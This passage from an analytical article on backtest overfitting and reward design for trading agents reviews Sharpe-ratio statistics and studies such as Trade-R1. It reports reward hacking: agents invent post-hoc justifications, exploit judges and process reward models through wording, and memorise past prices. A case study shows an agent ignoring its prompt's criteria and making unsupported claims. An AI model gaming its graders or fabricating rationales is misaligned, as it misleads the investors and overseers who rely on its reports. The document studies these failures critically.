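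Researchers also test many strategies on the same prices. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, gives the example of a popular rule that compares a share's recent average price with its average over a longer period. Even the simplest version has at least five adjustable settings, so there are billions of combinations to try across thousands of securities. To show the effect of trying so many combinations, scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an online tool that generates random returns and searches for the best days of the month to own the asset. After a few hundred tries, it finds very profitable rules, which then fail on new random returns.

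### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Investors often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return above a riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If a strategy has $q$ returns a year, with average excess return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its annual Sharpe ratio is $SR = \sqrt{q}\,\mu/\sigma$. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, start from a known result about how far an estimate based on $y$ years of data is likely to stray:

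$$\widehat{SR} \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(SR,\ \frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}\right)$$

For a worthless strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of data has a standard error of 1. Recording prices more often does not reduce this error. With 252 daily returns, the daily ratio has a standard error of about 0.063, but converting it to an annual figure multiplies the error by $\sqrt{252}$, which gives 1 again. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years of data before its expected result was two standard errors above zero.

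Luck can produce much better figures in a single year if the researcher tries enough strategies. The highest Sharpe ratio among $N$ independent worthless strategies is, on average, about

$$E_N \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac1N\right] + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\gamma$ is here the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. For 1,000 strategies the two terms in $\Phi^{-1}$ are 3.09 and 3.38, and their weighted average is about 3.26, close to the exact value of 3.24. If the winner's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, it appears to have beaten the riskless rate by about 32%, although its true advantage is zero. This is the optimizer's curse in the units that investors use. Even ten tries produce a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 by this formula.

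A longer test divides the expected maximum by $\sqrt{y}$. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best of $N$ worthless strategies would average some chosen Sharpe ratio $SR^*$:

$$\text{MinBTL} \approx \left(\frac{E_N}{SR^*}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{(SR^*)^2}$$

If $SR^* = 1$, a researcher with five years of data can test only 45 independent strategies, and testing 1,000 requires nearly 11 years of data. These lengths are minimums, because a researcher who has just that much data and finds a Sharpe ratio of 1 has found only what luck would be expected to produce.

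The calculation assumes that returns are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, and that the strategies are independent. The last assumption usually fails because variations on one rule result in holding the same shares on most days, so chance affects their returns in much the same way. If every pair of strategies had a correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 would average about 1.45 instead of 3.24. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the equivalent number of independent strategies and using that for $N$.

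A strategy chosen by luck can also lose money in future. Bailey and colleagues find that its expected returns become negative when past price movements affect later ones. For instance, if large price rises tend to reverse, the strategy that gained most from a past rise may still own the asset when the price falls. Even without this effect, trading costs would turn a zero return into a loss.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

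Instead of asking for a longer backtest, an investor can raise the standard that a result has to meet. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of strategies tried and for returns that aren't normally distributed. Their measure is

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR} - SR_0)\,\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\,\widehat{SR} + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right), \qquad SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\;E_N$$

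Here $T$ is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, not annual. $V$ is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios across the trials, so $SR_0$ is roughly the estimated Sharpe ratio of the luckiest of $N$ worthless strategies. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis $\gamma_4$ measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

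Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of daily returns. If it was the only strategy tried, its deflated Sharpe ratio is above 99.99%. If it was the best of ten independent strategies whose results varied only by chance, the deflated ratio is 99.8%. If it was the best of 1,000 such strategies, the deflated ratio drops to 89%, because $SR_0$ is then 1.46 in annual terms. Adding a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 lowers it to 87%. In this example, the number of trials matters far more than the shape of the returns.

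The 89% means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of $SR_0$ would score lower than this one 89% of the time. It is not the probability that this strategy is good, because that also depends on how common good strategies are, which the formula leaves out.

The correction also depends on a full count of trials, which Bailey and colleagues complain that published backtests almost never report. Reinforcement learning makes trials harder to count, because a single training run adjusts a policy thousands of times in response to the same prices. The run searches through a huge number of policies even if the researcher records one trial. The formula is therefore of little use for correcting an agent's score on its training prices, and makes more sense for comparing finished agents on prices that none of them trained on.

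### Splitting history in many ways

Holding back part of the data for a final test helps, but Bailey and colleagues argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that it works poorly for markets. Researchers already know roughly how markets moved in the held-back years and may design strategies with that in mind. Holding back the latest years also means designing the strategy without the data most relevant to the future. By one rule of thumb, the method needs at least 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. It also doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher tried.

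Their alternative uses every part of the record for both selection and testing. It has four steps:

1. Put the returns of all $N$ strategies in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per period, and cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Use half of the blocks for selection and the other half for testing. Repeat this for every possible choice of blocks. With 14 blocks, there are 3,432 ways to do it.
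3. In each split $c$, find the strategy that did best in the selection half and its rank $\bar r_c$ in the test half, where 1 is the worst and $N$ the best.
4. Calculate

$$\omega_c = \frac{\bar r_c}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda_c = \ln\frac{\omega_c}{1-\omega_c}, \qquad PBO = \Pr(\lambda_c < 0)$$

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the selected strategy ranks below the median in the test half. If all the strategies are equally good and have independent luck, the PBO should be about 50%, since the selected strategy is no more likely than any other to do well in the test half. If one strategy is clearly better than the rest, the PBO is close to zero.

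The method doesn't need a separate count of trials, but the table has to include the failed ones. The method also compares strategies only with each other. If one strategy loses 1% a month and all the others lose 5%, the first ranks best in every split and the PBO is zero, yet an investor should avoid them all. Every split rearranges the same few years, so none can show how the strategies would perform in conditions that didn't occur during those years.

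### Rejecting overfitted agents in cryptocurrency trading

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to reinforcement-learning agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies every five minutes. At each step, an agent saw its cash, its holdings, current prices and six indicators per currency, such as trading volume. Its reward was the change in its portfolio's value, minus a fee of 0.3% of each trade.

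The training data ran from February to April 2022. Gort and colleagues cut this period into five blocks and, in each of ten splits, trained on three blocks and validated on the other two. For each learning algorithm, they tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and network size, and kept the one with the best average validation result. They then estimated the PBO from the validation returns and rejected any agent with a PBO of 10% or more.

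The study compared PPO, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC. It also trained PPO with two conventional ways of choosing settings. The test period, 1 May to 27 June 2022, included two cryptocurrency market crashes.

| Agent or benchmark | PBO | Decision | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, five-fold cross-validation | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
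| TD3, ten splits | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, one validation period | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC, ten splits | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal holdings of all ten | | | −47.8% |
| Market index | | | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that the less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but the table gives little support for this. The best agent was one of the three accepted. The other two accepted agents lost more than one of the rejected agents did, and more than an investor who held all ten currencies. The agent with the lowest PBO lost over half its money. All five agents also traded the same currencies through the same two crashes, so their results are close to a single observation.

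The comparison against the benchmarks has a more serious problem. The agents sold everything when an index of market volatility passed about 90. Gort and colleagues set this threshold to the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, so the agents used information that no trader would have had in April.

The PBO estimates are doubtful too. For each combination of settings, Gort and colleagues average the returns from the ten validation sets position by position. Most of the five blocks come first in some validation sets and second in others, so the same prices can affect both the selection half and the test half. This overlap probably lowers the PBO estimates. They also treat the 10% cut-off as the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound agent, but PBO measures only how often the selected settings fell below the median.

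The paper is a useful early attempt to measure overfitting in trading agents, but it's weak evidence that rejecting agents by this rule improves returns.

### Language-model traders over two decades

Language models can read news and company reports in addition to prices, and several teams have reported that agents built on them trade very well. Most of their tests were short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one test of three stocks over three months and another of five stocks over six months. The chosen stocks were often famous winners such as Tesla and Amazon.

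Li, Kim and colleagues first repeated a published test of the trading agent FinMem, using the same market period, October 2022 to April 2023. The original report gave FinMem a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla stock. In the repeat, it scored 0.93 with the language model GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o. Because the period was the same, different market conditions can't explain the gap. The choice of model, the randomness of its answers or unreported details such as trading costs could all have contributed.

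They then built FINSABER, a testing system that covers 2004 to 2024. At the start of each test window, it picks stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500, including some that later left the stock market. This avoids survivorship bias, which arises when a backtest leaves out companies that failed. The table gives average results for two ways of picking stocks, at random and by how much they had risen recently (momentum). ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own recent values.

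| Strategy | Random: annual return | Random: Sharpe | Momentum: annual return | Momentum: Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent, another language-model trader, had the highest return on momentum stocks but took so much risk that its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10. To check for skill, Li, Kim and colleagues separated each agent's excess return into a part explained by the market and a remainder:

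$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta\,(R_m - R_f) + \varepsilon$$

Here $R_s$, $R_m$ and $R_f$ are the returns on the strategy, the market and a riskless asset, $\beta$ measures how strongly the strategy follows the market, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The usual measure of skill is $\alpha$, the average return left over after accounting for the riskless return and the strategy's exposure to the market. FinAgent's $\alpha$ was 6.6% on momentum stocks, but the p-value was 0.35, so luck could easily account for it. FinMem's $\alpha$ was negative, and FinMem spent five to nine times as much on trading fees as FinAgent.

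Li, Kim and colleagues also report that both agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. The evidence is stronger for rising markets. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. They counted a calendar year as a falling market only if the index dropped by at least 20%, which between 2004 and 2023 clearly happened only in 2008.

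Overall, this is strong evidence that the earlier results depended on a few stocks and a few months. The two agents were built on models from 2024, so it doesn't rule out better results from newer ones. The agents did poorly despite an unfair advantage, since their language models' training data probably included text about many of these years.

### Models that remember past prices

A language model trained on articles about 2023 may have memorised that a share rose that year. It can then trade that share profitably in a backtest of 2023 without forecasting anything, like the casino agent that memorised the recorded rolls. In this case, the model memorised the outcome before anyone began training it to trade.

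Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested for such memories in *Profit Mirage*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 a set of 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. One question was about Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. An answer within 1% earned full marks, and one within 3% earned half. The models averaged 85% on price questions and 90% on questions about trends over several weeks. Nobody could guess exact prices that well, so this is convincing evidence that the models remember them, at least for large, well-known companies.

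It's harder to show how much these memories help in trading. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published agents on Nasdaq-100 stocks, using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' results from April to September 2021 with those from July to December 2024, because the market rose by a little over 13% in both periods. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period.

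Memory would produce that pattern, but two half-years of data can't establish that it did. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two six-month periods has a standard error of about 2. If one agent's ratio fell from 2 to 1, the drop would be half a standard error. Five agents that use the same model on the same stocks don't provide five independent results. Two periods with equal market returns can also differ in volatility.

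*Profit Mirage* also overstates the collapse when it describes returns falling to "a statistical zero". In its own later test, from July 2024 to June 2025, FinAgent had a higher Sharpe ratio than buying and holding on all six assets, including Apple, Tesla and Bitcoin. But FinAgent did worse than buying and holding in FINSABER, even though the model could have remembered much of that test period. Models may remember little about ordinary companies in 2009, or agents may often fail to use what they remember. Alternatively, one year and six popular assets may be too little data to say much about FinAgent.

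In another experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues changed the agents' inputs by removing important news, replacing prices with random walks or altering financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. The researchers interpret this as reliance on memory, but an agent that always recommends buying would also never change its prediction, even if it remembered nothing.

In the clearest demonstration, the researchers trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. They then tested the models on the first half of 2022, which was part of that period. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen and from 55% to 77% for Llama. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to its level before training, so they had learned the training data at the expense of general ability.

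As a remedy, Li, Zeng and colleagues propose FactFin, in which the language model writes the code for a trading strategy instead of making each decision itself. A search procedure tries variations of the code, and a simulator favours strategies whose decisions change when the inputs do. FactFin had the highest return on each of the six assets in the 2024–25 test, with Sharpe ratios between 1.22 and 2.31.

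Code that reads only current data is less able to use remembered prices, although the model could still choose a type of strategy it knows worked. Searching through many versions also brings back the selection problem, and a strategy that reacted to every meaningless change in its inputs would do very well on the simulator's test. Each of those Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1 because it covers a single year. FactFin probably reduces the use of remembered prices, but the evidence that it trades profitably is much weaker.

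### Testing on prices that do not exist yet

Testing a model on days after its training data ends is the surest way to rule out memorization. In the master's thesis *Towards Smarter Trading*, Li (2026) trained small language models with GRPO and tested them on five stocks from November 2025 to March 2026, after both base models were released. Each model received a week of prices and indicators along with news and company accounts, then chose what to trade, how much, and at what prices to take a profit or cut a loss.

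The main reward came from running the portfolio forward for five trading days, with and without the proposed trade, and comparing the results. This isolates the trade's effect, but that effect still depends partly on luck. If the stock happened to rise over those five days, buying looks better than waiting in every comparison that GRPO makes. The thesis also passes the gain or loss through a function that flattens large values, which has the same drawback as capping rewards.

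Testing on prices from after the model was trained ensures that it can't have memorized them, but these prices accumulate slowly. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from five months of returns has a standard error of about 1.5. Testing on five stocks in the same market helps less than five independent tests would, because the stocks share much of the chance variation in their returns.

Live trading contests between language models have the same weakness, and ranking the models adds selection bias. If eight traders with no skill compete for two months and their luck is independent, the winner's annual Sharpe ratio will average about 3.5. That is higher than the average for the best of 1,000 strategies with no skill over a full year.

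A ranking based on few trades can also reflect luck. If each of the eight makes 40 trades with an even chance of winning, the best record will average about 61% wins. A trader with a true win rate of 55% on equal-sized bets needs about 400 independent trades to be two standard errors above chance. But 400 trades may contain far fewer independent bets, as with Polymarket questions about the same day. If traders borrow to enlarge some bets, the final ranking depends on even fewer.

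### Better predictions and lower profit

A trading agent can also lose money because its reward measures the wrong thing. *The Losing Winner*, a 2025 paper, describes a language model with 3 billion parameters that was trained with RLVR to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, steady or falling. It was rewarded for correct classifications. The trained model classified days significantly more accurately than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading.

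The paper blames the reward, which treats all correct answers as equally valuable. Profit also depends on how far the price moves and how much the agent bets. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $y$ the actual class, $a$ the size of the position and $r$ the return on Bitcoin, training and trading maximise different averages:

$$J_{\text{accuracy}} = \Pr(\hat y = y), \qquad J_{\text{profit}} = \mathbb{E}[a\,r]$$

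An agent that gains 1% on 60% of days and loses 2% on the rest loses 0.2% a day on average. An agent that gains 2% on 45% of days and loses 1% on the rest makes 0.35% a day. Training on accuracy would favour the first agent even with enough data to average out the luck, so accuracy and profit are a hackable pair of rewards under the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

If the model had overfitted to noise, its accuracy would fall on new days, just as an overfitted robot policy does worse in newly drawn simulations. A model whose accuracy holds up while its profit falls has probably learned the wrong task well. The remedy is then to change the reward, for example to profit after costs, although this makes the reward depend more on luck in the market.

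The explanation in *The Losing Winner* is plausible, but chance could also have lowered the trained model's return. Bitcoin has only one price history, and a few large moves can determine which of two agents earns more. Comparing the agents over several separate periods would help distinguish a mismatched reward from bad luck, as would checking whether the trained model's mistakes fell on the days with the largest moves.

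## Trade-R1: checking the reasoning behind a profitable trade

Rewarding a trading agent for profit also rewards it for lucky trades. Trade-R1, a training method that Sun and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps profit as the reward but adjusts it according to how well the agent justified the trade. A second language model, the judge, compares the agent's reasoning with the news. The aim is for the agent to learn less from a lucky trade with a poor justification than from a profitable trade with a good one.

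### Training on news and ten-day returns

The agent is Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each trading day, it receives about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of news, price trends, and comments from executives and analysts. The prompt also assigns one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for troubled companies with new managers. The agent writes out its reasoning and then names the stocks to trade.

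The market reward $r$ is the return on those stocks over the next ten trading days, minus the return of the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares and 0.3% for trading costs. Sun and colleagues trained the agent using GRPO, with eight answers per prompt, on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025. They tested it from July to October 2025 on Chinese shares and on US shares, which it had never trained on.

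According to Sun and colleagues, an agent trained on returns alone becomes a "momentum machine". It memorises which stocks rose during the training period, buys them regardless of the news, and invents a justification. They see a similar weakness in an earlier, similarly named system, *Trading-R1* (2025), whose market reward also depends on returns relative to the market. That reward levels off for large price moves, which reduces the influence of a single lucky jump, but like any capped reward, it can change which trades get the highest average reward.

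### Three checks and two rewards

Researchers training models on maths can grade individual steps of the reasoning, because a step is right or wrong whatever the final answer. A trading step such as "strong earnings should lift the share price" can't be checked against a known correct answer, so Trade-R1 checks whether the news, the reasoning and the decision are consistent with each other.

A program first finds every mention of the chosen stocks in the agent's input. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then keeps the passages closest to the agent's answer. This cuts the judge's reading from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 and halves the time each check takes. The judge, a model called Doubao-seed-1.8, gives three scores between 0 and 1:

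- **Factuality:** whether the evidence supports the reasoning.
- **Deduction:** whether the decision follows from the reasoning.
- **Consistency:** whether the decision fits the evidence.

The reasoning score $s$ is the average of the three. Because passages are selected by their similarity to the agent's own answer, a warning that the agent ignored may never reach the judge.

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining the score with the market reward. The fixed reward adds the same bonus for good reasoning whatever the return:

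$$G_{\text{fixed}} = r + 2s$$

The coupled reward multiplies the return by a factor that depends on the score:

$$G_{\text{coupled}} = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

With the coupled reward, a 4% gain adds 6 points if the reasoning is perfect and 2 if it is worthless. A 4% loss subtracts 4 points if the reasoning is perfect and 8 if it is worthless.

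### Results in China and the United States

The table gives means and standard deviations. The standard deviations for returns are across five random seeds. Those for the reasoning scores are so large that they are probably across individual answers.

| Training | Chinese return | Chinese reasoning score | US return | US reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 ± 0.17 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 ± 0.28 |
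| Return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 ± 0.35 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 ± 0.35 |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 ± 0.31 |
| Coupled reward | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 ± 0.31 |

Training on returns alone raised the return on Chinese shares by 5 points but halved the reasoning score. Adding either check kept the higher return and raised the score above its original level. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can learn to satisfy the judge without giving up profit in the market it trained on.

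The results are less encouraging on US shares, where all three kinds of training left the agent with a lower average return than the untrained model. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the coupled reward did better than return-only training, but the gap of 2.7 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, even counting just the variation between seeds. The improvement in reasoning also almost disappeared, with the coupled reward scoring 0.777 and the untrained model 0.774.

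A high return over these four months required little skill. The CSI 300 rose by 17.9% and the S&P 500 by 10.4%, and both indices had higher Sharpe ratios than any of the four versions of Qwen. The untrained Qwen earned more on Chinese shares than Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1, all much more capable models. On US shares, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest return in the study, 21.3%, and the lowest reasoning score, 0.47.

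The four-month test contains only about eight non-overlapping ten-day holding periods. Sun and colleagues split the money into ten portions, replaced one each day and held each for ten days, which smooths the results but doesn't add market history. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from four months of returns has a standard error of about 1.7. Training with five seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run traded through the same four months.

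### Removing parts of the method

Sun and colleagues compared the coupled formula with simply multiplying the return by the score. Under that simpler reward, a low score shrinks the penalty for a loss, so an agent that expects to lose money gets a higher reward by reasoning badly. The agent trained this way had an average score of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. With the coupled reward, the average score on losing trades was 0.966.

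This supports treating gains and losses differently, but the explanation is incomplete. The agent writes its reasoning before anyone knows the outcome, so it can lower its score specifically on losing trades only if it can recognise some of them in advance. If it can't, the losing trades may have been harder to justify from the news.

The other comparison gave the judge the full text instead of selected passages. The agent's return on Chinese shares dropped from 37.8% to 26.5%, and its reasoning score dropped from 0.97 to 0.81. The untrained model returned 32.6%, so in this test, training with a judge that had too much text to read seems to have been worse than no training.

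### Variance alone does not cause the hacking

Sun and colleagues write the observed return as $r = r^* + \xi$, where $r^*$ is the value that the agent's reasoning justifies and $\xi$ is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. They argue that when $\xi$ has a large variance, the learner cannot distinguish sound reasoning from luck, which leads to reward hacking.

The first half of the argument is right, but the second half doesn't follow. Zero-mean noise only slows learning unless training reuses the noise or selects on it.

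Trade-R1's training reuses the same market data many times. Each reward covers ten trading days, so the rewards for consecutive days share nine of them. A year has about 240 trading days, or about 24 separate ten-day periods. With 15 investment styles per day and eight answers per prompt, one pass through the year scores about 29,000 answers on those 24 periods.

The 24 periods provide only about 24 pieces of information about a broad habit, such as buying technology shares whatever the news. They contain more information overall, since thousands of Chinese companies have their own news and price movements. Suppose a broad habit has no true advantage and its excess return varies by 4 percentage points from one period to the next. Over the year, it would typically gain or lose about 20 points by luck. An agent that tries many such habits will find some that gained.

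A simpler explanation for the fall in the reasoning score is that return-only training doesn't reward reasoning. If technology shares really did have higher expected returns, an agent could learn to buy them every day, and its explanations could still drift away from the news. The lower score is good evidence that the reasoning no longer matched the evidence or the decision, but it doesn't establish that the profits came from luck.

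The returns are also ambiguous. An agent that had only memorised lucky stocks should do no better than the untrained model on new days, but the agent trained only on returns did better on Chinese shares. Perhaps it learned something useful about that market, or perhaps the winners of the training year happened to keep rising. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving the agent news from a different day and seeing whether it still picks the same stocks.

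### What the coupled reward encourages

Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the coupled reward reduces variance, but it covers only profitable trades. When $s = 0$, the coupled reward halves gains, which cuts their contribution to the variance to a quarter, but it doubles losses, which multiplies their contribution by four.

The calculation that follows is not in their paper. The two lines of the coupled reward can be combined into one:

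$$G_{\text{coupled}} = 1.25\,r + (s-0.75)\,|r|$$

Suppose the returns are pure noise, symmetric around zero, and the reasoning score is unrelated to whether the trade makes money. The first term then averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{coupled}}] = (s-0.75)\;\mathbb{E}|r|$$

The coupled reward therefore discourages poor reasoning by lowering its average reward, not by reducing the noise. If returns are normally distributed, the total variance is at least 1.56 times that of the return alone for any value of $s$, and about 1.77 times at $s=0$. Most of this increase comes from multiplying everything by 1.25, which GRPO's division cancels.

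As a side effect of the formula, when the score is above 0.75, the average reward rises with the typical size of the price move, even if the trade has no expected profit. The coupled agent's average score on Chinese shares was 0.974. At that score, a trade with no expected profit earns an average reward of about 0.9 if its ten-day return has a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 1.8 if the standard deviation is 10. Before GRPO's normalisation, the more volatile stock would therefore earn the same average reward as the other even if its expected ten-day return were about 0.7 points lower. Below 0.75, the formula favours less volatile stocks.

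The results are only weak evidence of this. On Chinese shares, the portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 12.0% with the coupled reward and 10.9% with return-only training, but the fixed reward, which has no such incentive, also produced a fall of 12.0%. On US shares, the coupled agent had a slightly smaller fall than the return-only agent.

Both rewards have a more basic problem once the agent has learned to satisfy the judge. If all eight answers to a prompt score 0.97, the coupled formula ranks them in the same order as their returns, so the luckiest answer again gets the largest advantage. The fixed reward adds the same bonus to every answer, which also leaves the order unchanged. Both rewards can stop an agent from neglecting its reasoning, but neither separates lucky trades from the rest when all are well argued.

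### Does better reasoning go with better outcomes?

Checking the reasoning can help with noisy outcomes only if the reasoning score contains information about the decision's quality. The best evidence that a score can do this comes from human forecasters. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed about 55,000 forecasts, each with a written explanation, from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored the explanations for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying, and a statistical model combined the scores into one measure.

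This measure had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. We would expect the second correlation to be higher because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. On a separate set of newer forecasts, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.46. The measure was better at identifying weak forecasters than at finding the best ones. It may therefore be useful for filtering out bad reasoning, but it explains less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts.

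Karvetski and colleagues used actual outcomes to set the weight of each pattern. Trade-R1 weights its three checks equally, without fitting the weights to outcomes, and the checks measure agreement between texts rather than habits known to improve forecasts. Trade-R1's agent is also trained to raise its score, unlike the forecasters.

The evidence from trading is weaker. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), groups of language models proposed portfolios, criticised each other's proposals and revised them. Another model graded the reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal claims. Across 210 runs, the grade correlated at 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with the return, neither distinguishable from zero. More structured prompts raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84 without consistently raising returns. The most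 structured prompts did reduce volatility, partly because the models left 17% of the money in cash instead of about 8%.

These correlations don't rule out a weak relationship. Even if all 210 runs were independent, the true correlation with the Sharpe ratio could be as high as 0.2, about the same as for single forecasts in the tournament. The runs reused 35 scenarios from only 12 quarters, so the uncertainty is greater than that. Luck also limits how high the correlation can be. If the quality of a decision accounts for 1% of the variation in returns, a perfect judge's scores would have only a 0.1 correlation with returns, and detecting it would take about 400 independent trades. The prompting result is harder to dismiss, because Trade-R1 also tries to improve decisions by raising the grade.

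In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined whether badly justified trades do worse. They had 13 language models trade ten Chinese technology stocks from March to June 2026 and audited every point at which a model traded. Two annotators compared the reasons for each trade with a list of important facts compiled without access to the model's report or later prices. At 67% of these points, the model had misused evidence, missed an important fact or left too little information to check. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest return, had at least one of these problems at 65% of its trading points.

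Liu and colleagues then replayed the period without the trades that had evidence gaps. The average return of the 12 models that had traded rose by 8.9 percentage points, but deleting the same number of buys and sells at random raised it by 5.3 points. The remaining 3.6 points are within the range that random deletion would often produce. The Sharpe ratio improved more than in at least 97.5% of the random deletions, so the audit may have identified some bad trades.

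The return in a replay of this kind is very sensitive to individual trades, because deleting a sale leaves the model holding the stock. In a later test with GPT-6 Sol, deleting 41 of 96 trades raised the return from 4.9% to 38.3%. One account over one four-month period is too little evidence to attribute such a large change to better reasoning.

Letting a model reason for longer is not a reliable substitute for improving the quality of its reasoning. *The Price of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment in which models reasoned for longer before scoring stocks, while the information, prompt and portfolio rules stayed fixed. The longer reasoning changed which stocks the models held but did not reproducibly improve returns after costs.

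### What a plausible rationale can show

A rationale can pass all of Trade-R1's checks and still lead to a bad trade. Suppose a company announces excellent profits, and the agent reports them correctly and recommends buying its shares. The facts support the reasoning, and the decision follows from it. But if other investors have already read the announcement and bid up the price, the trade has no expected profit. To catch this, the judge would need to know what the market had priced in, which is close to the original problem of predicting returns.

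In a case study from the Trade-R1 paper, an agent chose companies without evidence that they met all the criteria in its prompt. Its task, in a prompt dated 13 August 2025, was to find troubled companies with new management and falling debt. The agent noted repeatedly that it couldn't tell from the news whether any company had new management. It then chose five companies with good earnings or sales forecasts, reasoning that good results might be a sign of restructuring. One was CoreWeave, whose news item reported only that its sales guidance was above analysts' expectations. At one point the agent also mistook a 570% rise in another company's earnings over the previous year for earnings 570% above forecasts.

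Most of the agent's figures match the news, and buying after good results is a coherent strategy. But the prompt gives a different strategy, and nothing supports the agent's claims about restructuring. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) scores reasoning separately from returns because fluent text can contain faulty logic, wrong calculations or invented inputs. This is a sensible way to find such errors, but a trade that passes the reasoning test can still lose money.

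Judges can also mistake style for substance. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) of the company Blossom AI had three language models grade investment rationales. Fifty correct rationales of no more than 60 tokens scored 2.81 points lower on a five-point scale than ordinary rationales. The three judges agreed fairly well overall, but they disagreed a lot about whether a rationale respected the portfolio's limits, and the ranking of the trading models depended on which judge did the grading. Human readers in the forecasting tournament showed a related bias, rating longer explanations higher although length had almost no relationship with accuracy.

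Chang and colleagues point out that models can write a justification afterwards that has little to do with how they made the choice. Trade-R1's deduction score measures whether the decision follows from the rationale, so an agent could score well by picking a familiar stock first and then finding news to support it. To test for this, researchers would have to remove the cited news and see whether the decision changes.

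### Training against a judge

A judge that detects bad reasoning may become less useful once an agent is trained to maximize its scores. As the earlier experiments with faulty checkers showed, a rare error can become common if the agent learns to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model was trained against a process reward model (a network that grades reasoning steps). When researchers reworded the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

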